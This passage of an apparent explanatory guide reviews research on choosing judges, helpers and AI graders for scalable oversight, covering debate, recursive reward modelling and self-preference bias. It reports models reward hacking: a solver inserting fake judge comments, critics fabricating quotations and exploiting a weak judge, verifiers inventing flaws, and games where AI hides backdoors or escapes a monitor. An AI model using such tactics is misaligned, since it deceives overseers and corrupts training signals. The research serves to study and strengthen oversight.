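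With only five pairings, the explanation could also fit the results by chance. An irrelevant trait shared by three of the five would have a one-in-ten chance of matching exactly the three that gained, and Elasky and colleagues compared several possible explanations, which made it more likely that one would fit by chance. They call their explanation a hypothesis. In every pairing, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough.

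The follow-up added maths problems, which brought the count to five gains in eight pairings. The gpt-oss judge gained nothing on code but about 6 points on maths, so a principal can't assume that a judge that fails the test on one kind of work will fail on another. However, this judge did just as well on maths when it saw the answer without any arguments (0.750, compared with 0.746 after a debate). The critic had only undone the harm of the proposer's one-sided defence. A fair test therefore compares debate with plain marking, as the steps above do. The three original gains also appear in that comparison. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 0.719 on the answers alone and 0.906 after debates.

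One commenter on the post objected that this format isn't really adversarial, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer, and Elasky and colleagues agreed. Their judges heard from critics that had no reason to invent faults, but a critic rewarded in training for winning would have one.

### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues studied a judge under that pressure. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The stronger model started slightly below this level and soon passed it. The researchers ran the training once without a critic and once with the same model learning to play both solver and critic. They used the correct answers only for measurement.

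Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting remarks into its solutions that posed as comments by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

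With a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more training steps. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap to that level. The critic's two-point gain in peak accuracy is modest and comes from only a few training runs. The stability matters more in practice, because without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

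Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correlation declined steadily without a critic but took much longer to decline with one. They also found that exploiting the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across all questions, while each problem needs somewhat different maths. If so, a few exploitable training problems could do a lot of damage.

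Next, they weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems alone. This judge lost accuracy faster. One critique slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply slowed it more. With that extra round, the model became nearly as accurate as it had under the normal judge with a single critique. The extra round had not helped the normal judge. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) also found that more rounds made a weak judge harder to exploit. Instead of training, they picked the best of many attempts, which takes less compute.

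More debate can therefore make up for some missing skill in the judge, though the arguments themselves were poor. The critic facing the weakened judge fabricated quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold. The solver replied in capitals and with accusations of its own. Rebuttals are more useful when the critique may be a bluff, which is probably why they helped here but not in the study by Elasky and colleagues.

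Debate also needed a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe the longer argument. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge by default unless a rule like this restrains them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. To find a judge less biased toward length, a principal could pad critiques with empty text and see whether the verdicts change.

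The critic's instructions made little difference. The standard prompt told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A judge that had done well by relying on whether the critic agreed would then have lost its main source of information. The test with false critiques is the most important one for a judge used in training.

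A judge can also be too hard to persuade. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to set the critic's reward, without showing them to the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn, either of which would keep it from making full use of the critic's skill.

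Researchers don't yet agree on how much the opposed rewards contribute. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than no critic at all. Gould and colleagues found no measurable difference between optimising the proposer against a fixed critic and optimising both. If Gould and colleagues are right, much of the benefit comes from a second opinion, and the competition adds little.

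### A critic that learned to exploit the judge

A similar experiment had a worse result. In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to maths problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the four-turn version, it often agreed with the proposer at first, then denounced the solution in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

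The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway. This can happen because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge passes 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still earn more reward on average, so the proposer still learns to produce them, though from a noisier signal. The same judge would be useless for deciding which solutions to accept, since it would reject four out of five good ones. A principal choosing a judge for training can tolerate a harsh one if its J stays well above zero, but for a release decision the false-alarm rate matters separately from J.

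Wells and colleagues blame two features of their rules: the critic gained only when the judge rejected a solution, and it had the last word. The main version of the Google DeepMind experiment had both features, yet the judge still performed well. That judge was more capable, and the critic had a strict word limit. Kenton and colleagues also point to the difficulty of the problems. The models in the Wells experiment had nearly mastered their problems, so the team had to limit how long the models could reason. If nine solutions in ten are right, a critic that always objects invents a fault nine times in ten. No experiment has yet tested these differences one at a time, and the plots from Wells and colleagues come from a single random seed.

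### Judges who already have an opinion

Principals usually choose human judges when they want an overseer whose interests don't depend on how a model was trained. But these judges have expectations, often including that the AI is right. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, can then lead even an honest person to judge poorly.

In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each assessed GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they had about 20 minutes per question for online research. The research made them more confident even in wrong answers. Judging by their notes, this may have been because many found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support for it. One group also received a list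 of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but did no better (73% correct, compared with 74%).

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75% without catching a single error. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a judge when the model is mostly reliable. Recchia and colleagues found signs of the same problem in an influential earlier experiment, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people without it. On factual questions, the participants who talked to the model least did best. They may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. That strategy no longer provides oversight once the model knows nearly everything the judge knows. Principals should compare candidate judges on the cases where the model is wrong.

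In a smaller experiment that came closer to debate, Recchia and colleagues showed half of 192 participants an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers before they questioned a model. These participants were more accurate than the others when the model's answer was wrong, but there was no clear benefit overall. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the participants had no expertise in the subjects and saw no real exchange between debaters. Still, it suggests that a judge should see the opposing case before settling on a view.

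Experiments with fuller debates give more encouraging results for human judges. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debates raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains in both groups, while one-sided advice lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known scientific topics and balanced the judges so that about half began with a false belief. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but they were still wrong more than two times in five, so their judgments would be a very noisy training signal.

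AI judges can also have this bias. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about a topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The debates tended to strengthen Claude's initial view. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief, so principals should test each model for this bias.

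None of these debaters had trained to exploit their judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested tricks that such debaters might learn. Liu and colleagues wrote debates about detective stories in which one side used professional jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to the first facts presented. Among 369 participants, who earned a bonus for naming the real culprit, these tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates that swayed at least one AI judge in advance, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training similarly selects for whatever sways the judge.

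### When the judge is too weak for debate

Some judges may be too weak to benefit from a debate between two experts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Small models that judged a debate between the two chose correctly 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the strong models instead worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their answers, the judges were right 62.1% of the time. The weakest judges benefited most from this collaboration, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

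The collaborative method gets its result by relying less on the judge. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer almost every time, so it did almost no judging of its own. Always trusting the better of the two models would have been right 64.6% of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest and warn of false agreement. The method therefore needs less skill from the judge but better incentives in the models being judged, which is a poor trade-off for a principal who wanted a debate because those models might not be trustworthy.

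### A stronger judge from the debaters' own family

If weak judges are so easy to exploit, a developer might prefer to use its best model as the judge, even when the debaters are copies of that model. Wells and colleagues think developers may well do this, since many researchers consider recent models no less aligned than older ones. Their experiment offers some support for this choice. When they replaced the Llama judge with Qwen3-30B, the same model as the debaters, it too began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly and to a lesser degree. The new judge was also more capable than the old one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the same model as judge and debater.

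A judge trained similarly to the debaters may follow their reasoning more easily, but it may also share their blind spots. Debate is meant to help the judge find errors, but if the proposer and critic both miss one, even an unrelated judge has to find it unaided. Choosing a critic from a different model family than the proposer might therefore help more than choosing a judge from a different family. Favouritism seems a smaller worry in debate than it is for a lone grader. An AI judge may favour text by similar models, but this bias should partly cancel out when both debaters belong to its own family.

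The experiments so far can't settle this. Every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested was within one family, as was the Google DeepMind pairing. Kenton and colleagues list the similarity of judge and debaters among their study's limitations. When a reader proposed mixing families, Elasky and colleagues replied that they expected shared blind spots to be the stronger effect and would test it, but they give no result in their follow-up. Carro and colleagues used judges from several families, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Without any planted belief, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after the debates, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. These results don't show that the related judge was at a disadvantage, because its fall could be due to chance, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are unrelated to Claude, didn't improve either.

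A proper test would take two judges that are equally good at marking answers on their own, one from the debaters' model family and one from outside it, and train debaters against each. Until someone runs that test, a judge's resistance to false critiques is a better basis for choosing it than its family. A principal who uses the judge in training should measure that resistance again as training goes on, using new critiques from the current critic, because the critic may learn to mislead a judge that resisted it at the start.

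## Choosing the helpers in recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, someone has to choose a helper at every level, whereas a principal chooses the judge of a debate only once. Each helper influences the training of the next, so a poor early choice can affect systems built later.

### The procedure, level by level

Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers. Judging a whole paper is hard, so training could start with a narrower task, such as finding mistakes in an experiment. People train a helper to do this by rating its reports. The research agent then writes papers, and people use the helper's reports to rate them. These ratings train the research agent, which can later help people judge something harder.

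A helper might summarise the work, supply background information, explain what happens inside the new agent or solve a small part of the problem. Some kinds of help require more trust than others. The person can look at an error that a helper points out, but can't see what a summary left out without reading the original.

Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn what people want accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. They accept that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, though it holds if the agent has to explain its answer. The helpers' tasks also have to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the data in a paper are real, training does not discourage the research agent from making them up. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the judging and another look for gaps.

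*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an early large-scale version, in which a model's summaries of short passages helped people judge its summaries of longer ones. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system with several layers of checking. Mathematicians scored proofs, and the team trained a verifier to predict the scores. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. After rewarding the verifier for both its scores and its analyses, the team used the improved verifier to train the model that writes proofs.

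In the last two rounds, the AI models labelled new proofs without any human labels. The verifier analysed each proof many times, the meta-verifier confirmed or rejected the errors it reported, and the proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgements. Experts marked the final model's proofs for the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and gave it 118 out of 120. So layers of AI overseers can train a very strong system, at least where experts can still mark the finished work. The evidence about the helpers is weaker. The quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier that measured this had also supplied the reward.

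### How errors compound

Suppose each level preserves 95% of the reliability of the level below it. Five levels then preserve 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and ten preserve about 60%. The calculation is the same if every new helper has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious fault and one faulty helper spoils everything above it. The table shows how different precautions would change the five-level result.

| Arrangement at each level | Chance that all five levels are sound |
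|---|---|
| One helper, no other check | 77% |
| Three helpers vote, with independent faults | 96% |
| Three helpers vote, all with the same faults | 77% |
| One helper, and people catch half of the faults | 88% |
| One helper, and people catch 80% of faults at the first level, falling steadily to none at the fifth | 86% |

Taking a majority vote among three helpers helps a great deal if they make mistakes independently, because two of them will rarely be wrong at once. If all three share a fault, voting won't correct it, because they will all make the same mistake.

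A fault can also pass from one level to the next. Suppose people prefer confident reports, and the first helper learns from their ratings to trust confident writing. It then steers people towards confident work while they train the second helper, which picks up the same habit. The 77% figure doesn't apply here, because it is based on a new risk at every level. If only the first level can introduce the fault, the chain has a 95% chance of avoiding it. But if the fault gets in, no later helper will report it, and the agreement between levels will look like confirmation. Such faults can be hard to correct. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), AI critics sometimes kept their underlying model's mistaken belief even after researchers had shown them the right answer.

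People get several chances to find an inherited fault. If each check has an independent 50% chance of finding it, five checks find it 97% of the time. If people can't recognise that kind of fault at all, five checks are no better than one. Finding the fault late also means more retraining, because the developer has to retrain every level above the one where it began. Early checks are the most worthwhile, because people still understand the work and little depends on it yet.

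AI models can reduce the work these checks take. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a way of labelling proofs that combines agreement among several language models with layers of human auditing, and reports that it cut annotation effort by a factor of more than 12. The saving depends on treating agreement as a sign of correctness, so people should also audit some cases where all the models agree.

### Measuring a stack of overseers

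*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the main quantitative study of stacked oversight. In it, AI models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from evading oversight. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after two models argue. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

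Engels and colleagues rated every model as both overseer and evader on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. More capable models were generally better overseers. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability gave the evader little or no advantage. In Backdoor Code, it helped the evader more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models wrote backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

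Engels and colleagues used these results to calculate the chance of success if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then became the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances for each step. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally capable, and the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Their formula then gives a 9% chance of success with one step, 25% with two, 33% with four and 27% with eight. Smaller steps are easier, but more of them have to succeed. If the overseer has no advantage at equal capability, one step is best, and it succeeds only 1% of the time.

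For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate looks much better than the others only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. At this gap, a principal has little reason to rely on the stack in any of the games.

The figures are rough. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps and treated them as independent, but inherited faults would make later steps depend on earlier ones. They also told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and a model that isn't trying to evade its overseer should be easier to oversee. The general lessons, that each step should be small and that tasks should favour the overseer, are more useful than the percentages.

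### The newest model or an older one

The step is smallest when the helper is the newest model the principal already trusts. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that learn from their own practice, gives another reason to keep helpers up to date. An evaluator trained on earlier behaviour may still recognise the old failures but miss a stronger robot's subtler ones. In one experiment the review lists, the reward predicted by a fixed model rose while success on real hardware fell.

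The newest model is also likely to be the one most closely related to the system it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues allow for all the agents being copies of one model. OpenAI's code reviewer is nearly such a case, since it is the same underlying model as the code writer, trained for a different task. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on wholly AI-written changes, compared with 53% on human-written ones. When the researchers limited how long the reviewer could think, its catch rate also fell faster on AI-written code. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, and the gap is small. Shared blind spots would produce a gap in this direction, but AI-written code may simply contain errors that are harder to find.

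An older model has a longer record, so people have had more time to discover its faults. Its weakness matters less if it only comments on the work and doesn't decide whether to accept it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. On 60 competition maths problems, the small model alone solved 40% and the large one 71.7%. With the small model's criticism, the large one solved 75%, or two more problems.

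Some of the benefit in these experiments probably came from having a second try. On a test of following instructions, the larger model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 77.8% of the tasks without criticism, 90.9% with the most helpful critiques and 88.0% with the most misleading ones. The quality of the critique mattered more on hard science questions, where the model's success rate was 83.8% without criticism, 92.4% with the most helpful critiques and 83.3% with the most misleading ones. When Jin and colleagues later trained the larger model, they kept only critiques that had led to a correct answer, which they could identify because they knew the answers.

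A weak critic of this kind also depends on the stronger model to use its comments well. This is reasonable if the stronger model merely makes mistakes, but it gives little protection if training has rewarded that model for hiding them.

### A model trained only to criticise

Specialised training can give a helper more skill without making it more capable in general. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT on programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The contractors knew where the bugs were, so they could tell whether a critique had found them. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without this training would have needed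 about 30 times as much initial training compute to match CriticGPT's catch rate.

CriticGPT also found problems that people had missed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate comparison without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only answers where CriticGPT reported a problem. But CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer.

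More recent critics can outperform much stronger general models. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that a proof checker built on a 35-billion-parameter model did substantially better than GPT-5.5. The checker accepts a proof only if all eight passes find it correct. If the passes were independent and each had a 30% chance of detecting a flaw, eight would catch it 94% of the time. But if each pass also wrongly rejected 5% of good proofs, the eight together would reject 34% of them. Repeating passes with the same model also doesn't help catch a flaw that the model always misses.

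The acceptable number of false alarms depends on who reads the criticism. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker during training but make the reviewer for programmers more selective, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. A helper in recursive reward modelling advises a person whose ratings train a model, so it needs to catch enough flaws to protect the training without wearing the person out with false alarms.

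A critic's failure to report a flaw is weak evidence that the work is good. Saunders and colleagues measured both how well models could tell flawed answers from sound ones and how well they could point out a flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the gap between the two abilities didn't clearly close. Even a large model may therefore have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in its criticism. McAleese and colleagues describe criticism as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and say they don't know when a further step would be worthwhile.

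### Several helpers of different origin

Helpers built by different developers or trained on different data are the best protection against independent faults, as the voting example showed. Choosing the most accurate ones may still be a mistake. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for a simple class of learners that the student's error depends on which of a supervisor's errors it absorbs. A student can filter out errors it cannot represent, but it learns the others in full. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

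Comparing the helpers with each other isn't enough to determine which to trust. Disagreements show how their errors differ, but comparison can't reveal an error they all share. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' labels are exactly the same, yet the student should give the first of the two supervisors five-eighths of the weight in one case and three-eighths in the other. The student can't distinguish the cases with any amount of unlabelled data. The result covers linear learners, so it may not apply exactly to training large language models, but the problem of shared errors isn't limited to linear learners.

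### Errors built in before anyone can see them

The most serious objection to recursive reward modelling is that a helper's error may be too subtle for people to notice, and by the time a more capable helper could detect it, the error has already shaped that helper's training. On this view, each model can be at most as well aligned as its predecessor, and is probably less so.

One reply is that student models don't copy all of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training a GPT-4-level model only on a GPT-2-level model's labels. The student did better than its teacher, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts. The size of the effect varies greatly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared a weak teacher with a strong student trained on correct labels, and measured how much of the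 gap they could close using only the teacher's labels. Two researchers closed 23% in a week. A team of AI agents then found methods that closed 97%, but the agents could check their progress against the correct labels as often as they liked. One of the agents' best methods brought no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

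Defenders of the procedure also argue that a more capable helper can find more of the situations where a model misbehaves, so developers can train the next model on a wider range of them. This could make each generation better than the last, provided the helper recognises the misbehaviour as a fault.

The best evidence against inevitable decline comes from systems with an outside check. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), an AI agent trained eight generations of models to label satellite and aerial images, starting with six labelled images. Each generation learned from labels produced by the best model so far, as judged by a test the agent could not inspect. The score rose every time, from 56.7 to 61.9. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) shows how much an outside check can help. A model that draws charts improved by 0.5% and 1.2% on two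 levels of difficulty when it trained on the better of its own attempts, and by 8.6% and 4.2% when it trained on charts that a program had drawn correctly.

Recursive reward modelling is meant for tasks that have no such check, so these results don't fully answer the objection. They do suggest keeping some problems with known answers at every level, even if they are easier or narrower than the real task. Li and Cai's theory suggests that the number needed may be manageable. In their setting, the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on the number of supervisors and how their errors differ, and does not grow with the size of the student.

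## Choosing an AI grader or auditor

The first step in choosing a single AI grader is also to test candidates on problems with known answers, which measures how often each one is right. A principal then has to test separately whether a candidate makes the same mistakes as the system it will judge, and whether it favours that system's work for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Equally accurate graders can catch different errors

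Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. Two candidate overseers answer the same questions, and each also gets 20 wrong. Overseer A makes 16 of its mistakes on questions the system also got wrong, while overseer B makes only 4 of its mistakes on those questions. Each overseer then grades the system's answers by comparing them with its own.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
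|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with the system | 92% | 68% |
| System's errors caught | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Catch rate minus false-alarm rate (J) | 15 points | 60 points |
| CAPA | 0.75 | 0 |

B catches four times as many errors. It also rejects more right answers, but its J is still four times as high.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of this overlap, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure in the last row, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

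CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree if their mistakes were independent. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and each question has k options, it is

p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

Dividing by k − 1 assumes that a model is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options when it errs. In the example, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. A agrees with the system on 92% of the questions, so its CAPA is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. B agrees as often as chance predicts, so its CAPA is 0. A pair that disagreed more often than chance predicts would have a negative score.

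An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as alike whenever both are wrong. CAPA counts them as alike only when they give the same wrong answer, which suits oversight better because an overseer with a different wrong answer would still reject the system's answer. If the questions had four options and A gave the same wrong answer as the system all 16 times, CAPA would be 0.77. If A gave a different wrong answer 8 of those times, CAPA would be 0.54. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided don't count as firmly agreeing or disagreeing.

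To test whether a judge's similarity to a model affects its grading, Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

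Goel and colleagues compare this to affinity bias, the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. But shared error can produce the same pattern without any favouritism. In the example above, overseer A passes 92 of the system's answers and overseer B passes 68, when the true number is 80, and both are only applying what they believe. Hiding the author's name would change neither figure. A grader that makes different mistakes helps, as does a check that doesn't rely on the grader's own knowledge, such as running a program. The experiment also can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities.

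Graders that make different mistakes from the models they grade may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The models all date from 2025 or earlier and the test was multiple choice, so the trend may not hold for current models doing open-ended work. Still, a principal can't assume that a grader from another company will make different mistakes.

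Overlap also matters in training. In experiments with 12 pairs of a small supervisor and a larger student, the student learned more from the supervisor's labels on tasks where the two were less alike. Some of what the students learned was new to them. The supervisors got some questions right that the students got wrong even after training on correct answers. When the students were trained on the supervisors' labels instead, they got 42% of those questions right.

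### Earned and unearned self-preference

A grader is most similar to the model it grades when they are the same model. Early studies found that models often chose their own answers over those of other models, and that stronger models did so more. Those choices may be correct, because a strong model's answers are often better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates legitimate from harmful self-preference by using maths problems, factual questions and short programs, whose answers can be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first answer couldn't decide the result. When exactly one answer in a pair was right, self-preference counted as legitimate if the judge picked its own right answer and harmful if it picked its own wrong one.

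Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. Much of their self-preference was legitimate, because the answers of their own that they preferred were often correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer in one of these pairs, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it chose that answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. On both tasks, stronger models made fewer mistakes than weaker ones but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

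The 97% and the 86% are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose it has the right answer in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and picks its own answer in 98% of those, or 941 times. In the other 40 pairs, it picks its own answer 34 times. It is then right in 941 of the 975 pairs where it picks its own answer, yet it misses about six of every seven of its own mistakes. Those mistakes are the cases that matter if the grader is overseeing itself or a close copy. Better generators are better judges on average, but that average includes many cases with no error to catch.

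Even the 86% doesn't measure favouritism alone. A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it recognises something in that answer, or because the problem is hard and any plausible wrong answer would have misled it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for the second possibility. For each question that a judge had got wrong, the judge also compared another model's wrong answer with the better answer. Only the extra support that the judge gives to its own wrong answer counts as self-preference.

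Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference went beyond the control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. GPT-4 even gave less support to its own inferior news summaries than to other models' inferior summaries. Some of the larger models still clearly favored their own answers. For two of these judges, each on two tasks, the table shows the average probability they assigned to a wrong answer being the better one.

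| Judge and task | Its own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54% | 34% | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, facts | 62% | 43% | 19 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, facts | 65% | 42% | 23 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 21% | 25% | −4 points |

Strong models make few mistakes on these tests, so the figures come from small samples, with only 20 questions in the first row. The last two rows show that the same judge can be biased on one kind of work and not on another.

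The control also changes which grader looks best. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had the third-lowest raw rate of harmful self-preference among 11 judges, but the highest rate after the control was applied. A principal who chose by the raw rates could have picked one of the worst models for judging its own code.

The control's most important result for a principal is in the middle column of the table. Barring a grader from judging its own work would remove the excess but leave the errors it makes with anyone's work. These are larger, and some may be shared, because the other model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the judge. When Roytburg and colleagues kept only cases where the two wrong answers matched, their findings stayed much the same, though less precise. So the excess seems to come from something besides the answer itself, perhaps its wording or the steps leading to it.

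Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that the effect was inconsistent and that Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning.

### Leaning towards a family or a company

The judges in those two studies are old by now, but *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents act, provides a check on newer ones. Its judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the models it tested. The researchers therefore took 250 cases for each tested model that shared a developer with a judge, replaced that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and repeated the marking. The results changed most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose conduct the original panel labelled safe in 76.4% of cases and the altered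 panel in 74.4%.

A difference of two points could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.1 to 4.8 points, so the test can't rule out a lean of several points either. The researchers also replaced only one judge at a time, so the other two would dilute any lean in the new one. The result suggests that a mixed panel gives fairly safe totals, but it is weaker evidence about using one of these models as the only judge.

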